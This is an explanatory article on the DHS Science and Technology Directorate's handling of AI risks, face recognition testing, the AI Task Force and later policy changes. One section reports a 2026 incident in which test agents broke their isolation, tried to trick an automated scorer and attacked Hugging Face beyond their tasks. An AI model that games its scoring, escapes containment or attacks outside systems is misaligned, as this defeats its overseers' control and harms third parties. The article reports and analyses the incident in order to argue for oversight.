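In the April 2023 keynote, Kusnezov described future power and water networks that would run with little human attention. According to Defense One, he said their devices would be "talking to each other" through microcode "that we'll never be aware of". He seems to have used "microcode" to mean any software embedded in equipment, rather than its strict meaning of the lowest-level instructions inside a processor. He noticed the same thing at the 2024 consumer electronics fair, where everyday objects were doing things "machine to machine that you're not aware of", he told Redefining CyberSecurity.

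Suppose a sensor in a water tank reports the level to a controller that switches a pump on and off. An attacker who takes over the sensor can make it report that the tank is nearly empty. The controller keeps the pump running until the tank overflows, even though both are working correctly. Someone watching the tank would notice, but nobody reads the thousands of messages that pass between devices in a large network. The Stuxnet worm, which came to light in 2010, also faked readings, showing operators normal ones while it changed the speed of Iranian centrifuges. Each additional connected device gives attackers another possible way in. Kusnezov told AFCEA that smarter sensors and "edge devices", which process data where they collect it, can create gaps in an organisation's systems.

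The danger Kusnezov described comes from automation that nobody watches, and it would exist without AI. AI adds to it by taking over more of the decisions and by helping attackers. DHS has mostly warned about attackers' use of AI. According to MeriTalk, the department reported in its threat assessment for 2024 that hackers had begun testing AI-developed malware against targets that included pipelines and railways. A year later, in a passage MeriTalk quotes, the department expected generative AI to improve hackers' tools "incrementally". Both warnings support his separate remark in October 2023 that AI would enhance ordinary cyberattacks, but they are not evidence about hidden traffic between devices.

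AI may also help defenders. Amir Sadovnik of Oak Ridge National Laboratory told reporters in April 2024 that security software has traditionally looked for known attacks, whereas AI can generalise to unfamiliar ones. If that holds up in practice, it partly answers the worry that systems trained on past data are of little use against surprises.

### What "beyond a cyber problem" means

Unlike ordinary cyberattacks, several of Kusnezov's scenarios do not require access to a computer system. A swatter who calls 911 deceives the dispatcher while the telephone system works normally. A deepfaked applicant exploits an officer's trust in video, and a message to an exile needs only an ordinary phone. Patching software does not help in these cases, but better procedures might, such as calling the school back on a known number or asking an applicant whose identity is in doubt to come to an office.

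Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a call-centre trade magazine, similarly lists AI-generated deception separately from cyberattacks on emergency systems. Its category of deception includes manipulated photographs and video as well as synthetic voices. APCO International, a professional body for emergency communications, describes call centres as working where "cyber deception and real-world emergency response" meet.

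Much of AI security is still a cyber problem. Kusnezov told Federal News Network that an attacker can subvert an AI system without touching it. For an attacker who has access, though, ordinary cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical adversarial attacks, according to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025). An intruder who can replace the model or corrupt its data does not need to fool the system's camera.

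Another difference from cyberattacks, according to the AFCEA article, is that victims of AI-enabled attacks have "no point of contact for reporting and resolution". This is the journalist's sentence, which comes between remarks by Sadovnik and Kusnezov and is attributed to neither. It is overstated, because a swatting victim can go to the police or the FBI, and the victim of a fake lawyer can complain to the Federal Trade Commission. The real gap is that these agencies' totals do not show how much harm AI is doing, because cases are sorted by type of crime and victims often can't tell whether AI was involved.

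### The Directorate's study and the call for standards

The Directorate's main written work on these dangers is *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Adversarial Artificial Intelligence Threats*, one of the four papers in its Preparedness Series. According to CISA, it introduces the concepts and explores future threats, risks and ways to reduce them, so that DHS can develop a "risk-informed approach". Such an approach generally means ranking dangers by how likely and how harmful they are, and spending accordingly. Kusnezov's own list needs this kind of ranking, which he did not provide in these talks. A hoax call is common and usually over within a day, while a successful attack on a power grid would be rare and could be disastrous.

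Kusnezov wanted domestic and international standards for infrastructure because "the innovation here is global", according to Defense One. He did not say what they should contain. A useful standard might require devices to prove their identity to each other, keep a log that a person can read, and let operators switch to manual control. International agreement would help because utilities buy equipment from many countries.

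Manufacturers follow standards because they want to sell their products. Swatters and foreign intelligence services will ignore them, so standards against fake calls and videos would have to bind the telephone companies and AI developers whose services these groups use.

### AI that acts against its operators' intentions

In all of these scenarios, someone intends harm, either by using AI to deceive people or by attacking a system. Kusnezov came closest to describing an unintended danger in April 2023, when he mentioned errors in ChatGPT alongside deepfakes. A chatbot's factual errors are a modest kind of failure. An AI system can also pursue its assigned task by means its operators never wanted.

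In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. About 1,200 agents that it had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to trick the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. METR, an independent evaluator, warns that it had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis, but the main events are not in doubt. An attack on this scale goes far beyond the incremental gains that DHS had forecast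 for 2025.

Kusnezov does not discuss such a case in these talks and interviews. His description of devices exchanging code unseen is similar in one respect, because OpenAI's agents also communicated through a channel that nobody had planned. But he expected adversaries to exploit the hidden traffic, and did not suggest that the systems themselves might use it in unwanted ways. His broader warning, "I can't forecast what'll happen", as quoted by GovCon Wire, is too general to offer guidance about this case.

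DHS as a whole named a slightly wider range of risks than Kusnezov did. Its guidelines for critical infrastructure listed attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems, and "failures in AI design and implementation", according to SoS-VO's *DHS Publishes Guidelines and Report to Secure Critical Infrastructure*. The last category is broad enough to include agents that break out of a test.

The omission matters because most defences against misuse focus on the user. A company can check who its customers are and refuse harmful requests, and the police can prosecute. At OpenAI the users were the company's own staff, who had not asked for an attack on Hugging Face, so checks on the user would have found nothing wrong. A water company that lets AI agents run its pumps would need to limit what the agents can reach and have someone watch what they do, even if no adversary ever targets it.

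## Testing AI: face recognition trials, the AI Task Force and the 2023 executive order

In the summer of 2024, Kusnezov's priority was to create what AFCEA called "go-to places" where DHS could test and evaluate technology. "The appetite is too ferocious," he said of the rush to adopt new tools, and he asked how anyone would deal with the risks. DHS already had such a place for face recognition, the Directorate's Maryland Test Facility in Upper Marlboro, which opened years before he arrived. Its trials illustrate the kind of testing he wanted and how much work it takes to test even one kind of AI properly.

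### How face matching goes wrong

At many airport checkpoints, a TSA machine called CAT-2 photographs the traveller and compares the picture with the one on their identity document. This is one-to-one matching, because the machine checks only whether two pictures show the same person. The software scores how alike the two faces are and reports a match if the score is above a threshold.

The software can wrongly reject a traveller holding their own passport (a false non-match) or wrongly accept someone holding another person's (a false match). Raising the threshold for a match reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so a single accuracy figure means little unless it is clear which error it measures. At a checkpoint, a false non-match usually causes a delay of a few seconds while an officer looks at the document, whereas a false match could let someone fly under another name.

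Investigators more often use one-to-many matching, which compares one face with a whole gallery. Every extra face in the gallery is another chance of a false match. A false match rate of one in 10,000 comparisons is tolerable at a checkpoint, but a search of a million faces at the same setting would return about 100 wrong people. One-to-many searches therefore need much stricter thresholds, and good results at a checkpoint do not show that these searches will be accurate.

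### The Maryland trials

The facility brings in volunteers, sends them through a mock checkpoint and records what each system does. The staff know who every volunteer is, so they can count the errors, which an airport usually cannot do.

In 2022 the Directorate tested whether cameras could identify small groups on the move without photographing bystanders. The trial lasted 11 days and used 575 volunteers from 54 countries, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS announces results of 2022 Biometric Technology Rally*. Volunteers walked through in groups of two or four. The Directorate paired each of four camera systems with each of ten matching algorithms, which gave 40 combinations. This helps to locate faults, because a camera that does badly with all ten algorithms is probably the source of the problem.

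Only 17 of the 40 combinations met the Directorate's threshold for identifying people correctly, Defense Daily reported. Two more camera vendors had dropped out before testing began. Some systems still performed differently for different demographic groups, according to MeriTalk. The Directorate did not name the vendors, which presumably makes companies more willing to take part, but an airport cannot use the published results to choose a product.

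DHS released those results in February 2023, five months after Kusnezov took office, so he inherited the method. In September 2023, Directive 026-11 extended the method's use by requiring DHS to test all its face recognition and face capture systems, including for bias.

### What DHS reported in January 2025

DHS published results under the directive on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of president. It had identified 14 uses of the technology and reported on eight of them. HSToday's *Results of 2024 Report on DHS’s Use of Facial Recognition* lists five CBP systems for people entering or leaving the country, two TSA systems, and HSI's use of face recognition in child exploitation cases. The reviews drew on direct tests, operating statistics and other organisations' test results, so the evidence was stronger for some uses than for others.

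The Directorate tested TSA's systems in 2023 and 2024 with more than 1,600 volunteers, according to Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025). CAT-2 worked more than 99% of the time on average and took 23 seconds per person. MeriTalk gave these success rates for particular groups:

| System and step | Higher success rate | Lower success rate |
|---|---|---|
| TSA CAT-2, face matching | Over 99% for white volunteers | 98% for Black volunteers |
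| CBP systems, face matching | Over 99% for people with lighter skin | 98% for people with darker skin |
| CBP Global Entry touchless portals, face matching | Over 99% for other age groups | 97% for people aged 18 to 30 |
| TSA Touchless PreCheck prototype, face detection | Up to 97% | As low as 88%, with less success for people with darker skin |

These are good results for a system whose failures usually cause a short wait, but the gaps between groups look larger when expressed as failure rates. If CAT-2 works for 98% of Black travellers and more than 99% of white travellers, it fails Black travellers at least twice as often.

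The trial was too small to show whether gaps of that size are real. DHS acknowledged in its discussion of the CBP systems that it had designed this round of testing to detect only differences of five percentage points or more, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases ‘comprehensive’ report on use of face biometric systems*. In a group of 400 volunteers, a 98% success rate means eight failures and a 99% rate means four, a difference that could easily be chance. A five-point threshold is very coarse for systems that fail only 1% or 2% of the time, because the test could not reliably detect a system that failed 1% of one group and 5% of another. DHS's finding that CAT-2's results did not vary significantly by race or skin tone therefore does not prove that the system treats everyone equally. DHS said it would keep monitoring the gaps and refine its methods.

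The success rates also cover only people who gave their true identities, so they do not measure how often an impostor would get through, which matters more for security. Volunteers in a test hall may be easier to photograph than tired families at an airport. Nextgov reported that TSA also does limited field testing and that the Directorate independently analyses the results.

The most useful finding was that the Touchless PreCheck prototype captured faces only 93% of the time, so about one volunteer in 14 ran into a problem. The cause was the algorithm that checks whether a photograph contains a face before a different algorithm tries to match it. The matching algorithm, which Hysen had assured Congress in September 2023 was "thoroughly tested" and unbiased, worked more than 99% of the time. TSA added a manual photograph, which takes two or three seconds, and began looking for a better face-detection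 algorithm. Testing only the matching would have missed the problem, which is a strong argument for the kind of test site Kusnezov wanted.

### Selfies and identity fraud

The Directorate ran separate trials with NIST and other agencies on remote identity checks, in which a person photographs an identity document and then takes a selfie. A complete check has to establish that the document is genuine, that the selfie comes from a live person, and that both show the same face. The Directorate tested each of these steps on its own.

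The results for selfie matching were mixed. The benchmark was a false non-match rate of no more than 1% with the software set to allow one false match in 10,000. Of 30 combinations, 23 met it with photographs taken under controlled conditions and 25 met it with uncontrolled selfies, according to Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance*. The highest median error for any group was 0.35%, for Black participants in the controlled test. At an earlier stage of the process, some combinations made more errors on uncontrolled selfies of men, people over 60 and people with the darkest skin.

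The median is reassuring about the technology as a whole, but a benefits agency buys one system, which could be among the roughly one-fifth of combinations that missed the benchmark.

Matching also gives the least protection against the deepfaked interviews that worried Kusnezov. A good deepfake shows the right face, so a better matching algorithm may accept it more readily. The check for a live person has to catch it, and that check needs testing against people trying to beat it. Kusnezov was thinking of both this kind of weakness and ordinary error when he told AFCEA that face recognition required a deep analysis of vulnerabilities.

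### The AI Task Force

Secretary Mayorkas ordered the creation of the AI Task Force in April 2023. He wanted it to find ways for AI to screen cargo, identify goods made with forced labour, stop fentanyl and help find victims of child exploitation, and to study how AI would affect critical infrastructure. Its two chairs were Kusnezov, who looked after research, and Hysen, who looked after operations and policy.

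In autumn 2023 Kusnezov said the Task Force would first survey what the components were already doing with AI, then pick out larger opportunities. Starting with a survey made sense because the components had been buying and building AI on their own, and headquarters did not know about all of it.

The clearest early product was a set of rules that DHS (2023) credited to the Task Force. Mayorkas signed the first, Policy Statement 139-06, in August 2023. Congress had required it in that year's defence authorisation act. It bars DHS from using AI to make or support decisions based on the "inappropriate consideration" of race, religion, nationality and other characteristics. The word "inappropriate" can be interpreted broadly, since immigration law often requires officers to consider nationality. Directive 026-11 on face recognition, issued in September, was much more specific.

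The Task Force also oversaw trials of generative AI, which produces text or images. The department's AI roadmap, which Mayorkas and Hysen unveiled in March 2024, included three. HSI would use a language model to search and summarise investigative reports, FEMA would help local governments draft plans for reducing disaster risk, and Citizenship and Immigration Services would train officers with simulated interviews. The components ran these projects, which were useful but fairly modest. Hysen's side of the department also led hiring for a 50-person "AI Corps", which had its first ten members by June 2024. DHS launched a chatbot for its staff in December 2024 and also published a playbook for other public agencies, Nextgov/FCW reported.

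The Directorate's main role in the roadmap was testing. The plan was for a "federated" AI testbed, a network of sites that would independently assess systems for DHS components. A few months later, Kusnezov was still saying that DHS needed to develop places to test AI, which suggests that the network was far from finished.

An early 2025 audit by the department's inspector general raised concerns that DHS relied on AI vendors' assessments of their own products and did little validation itself, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*. Face recognition was the exception, with its own test hall and directive. The inspector general recommended a full plan for carrying out the AI strategy, stronger privacy reviews and a finished framework for managing AI risks.

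### What the 2023 executive order asked for

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It gave DHS many tasks, and other offices led the best-known ones.

The order required the department to turn NIST's general advice on AI risk into safety guidelines for the owners of critical infrastructure. DHS published these in April 2024, using CISA's analysis of risk assessments from the agencies responsible for each sector. CISA also ran a trial of AI for finding weaknesses in government software. Mayorkas chaired the advisory board on AI safety and security that the order called for. Citizenship and Immigration Services handled the changes meant to bring more foreign AI experts to the United States.

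DHS also had to report on whether AI could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and on how AI might be used against such threats. Kusnezov has a nuclear background, but the department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office led the work. The report warned that as AI tools became more capable and more widely available, they could over time make an attack easier to attempt or more likely to succeed. It also warned that AI could make gaps in existing chemical and biological security rules more dangerous.

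The Directorate's face recognition trials began years before the order and did not depend on it. DHS also issued Directive 026-11 about seven weeks before Biden signed the order. The order mattered more for the department's general rules, because it led the White House budget office to issue requirements in March 2024 for every agency's use of AI. DHS said that where these requirements differed from its own policies, it followed the stricter ones.

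### After January 2025

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended its instructions to agencies but did not undo the work they had finished or cancel the department's own policies. In April 2025 the budget office replaced its 2024 requirements with a new memo, which still requires safeguards for "high-impact" AI. The Task Force lost both its chairs in January 2025, and it is unclear whether it still exists in any form.

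The status of the face recognition directive is also unclear. It was still on the DHS website on 14 February 2025 and disappeared soon afterwards, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website* (2025). A DHS spokesperson said that such removals did "not represent a change in policy". But when the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, looked into TSA's face recognition that spring, DHS did not clarify whether the directive still applied. The staff also found that the department's chief privacy officer had not reviewed TSA's system as the directive required, according to EPIC's *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA’s Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary* (2025), so DHS had not fully followed the directive even before removing it from the website.

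Whether the directive applies matters because DHS now uses face recognition in much more contentious ways. Immigration agents carry a phone app called Mobile Fortify to scan people's faces in the street. People cannot refuse, even if they are US citizens, and the app keeps new scans for 15 years, according to ICE and DHS documents described in Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy*. The lack of an opt-out may be legal, since DHS offered one only for uses outside law enforcement. Two other parts of the directive are harder to avoid. The first bars using a face match as the sole basis for civil enforcement, which includes most immigration arrests. Yet Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE officials had described a match in the app as a "definitive determination" of someone's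 status, even over a birth certificate. The second forbids using the technology to target people for exercising their constitutional rights. DHS personnel have used it while detaining American protesters, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). This does not prove that agents targeted them for protesting, but the rule was meant for cases of this kind.

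The January 2025 results are weak evidence that Mobile Fortify is accurate, because they did not cover the app and the best of them came from comparing a cooperative volunteer with one document. Mobile Fortify draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images. If an agent searched all of them with software that wrongly matched only one in every 100 million pairs of strangers, the search would still return about 12 wrong images. The real system may search fewer images or use a stricter threshold. A trial with volunteers and photographs taken in the street could measure how often the app identifies the wrong person, and DHS should publish the results of one before agents treat a match as conclusive.

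Daniel Tamburello was the Directorate's acting head until Pedro Allende, formerly Florida's Secretary of Management Services, took over around the end of 2025. In HSToday's *Pedro Allende Confirmed as New Under Secretary of Science and Technology*, Allende called the Directorate the "primary engine" of the department's research, development, testing and evaluation. That is close to the statutory job description and gives little indication of what he wants from AI. The Directorate's summary of 2025, reprinted in UAS Vision's *DHS Science and Technology Directorate*, emphasized border work, including an analytics platform that helps CBP track aircraft and boats.

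Its clearest AI testing in 2026 is the extended series of identity-fraud trials, which can at least show which commercial products catch deepfakes.
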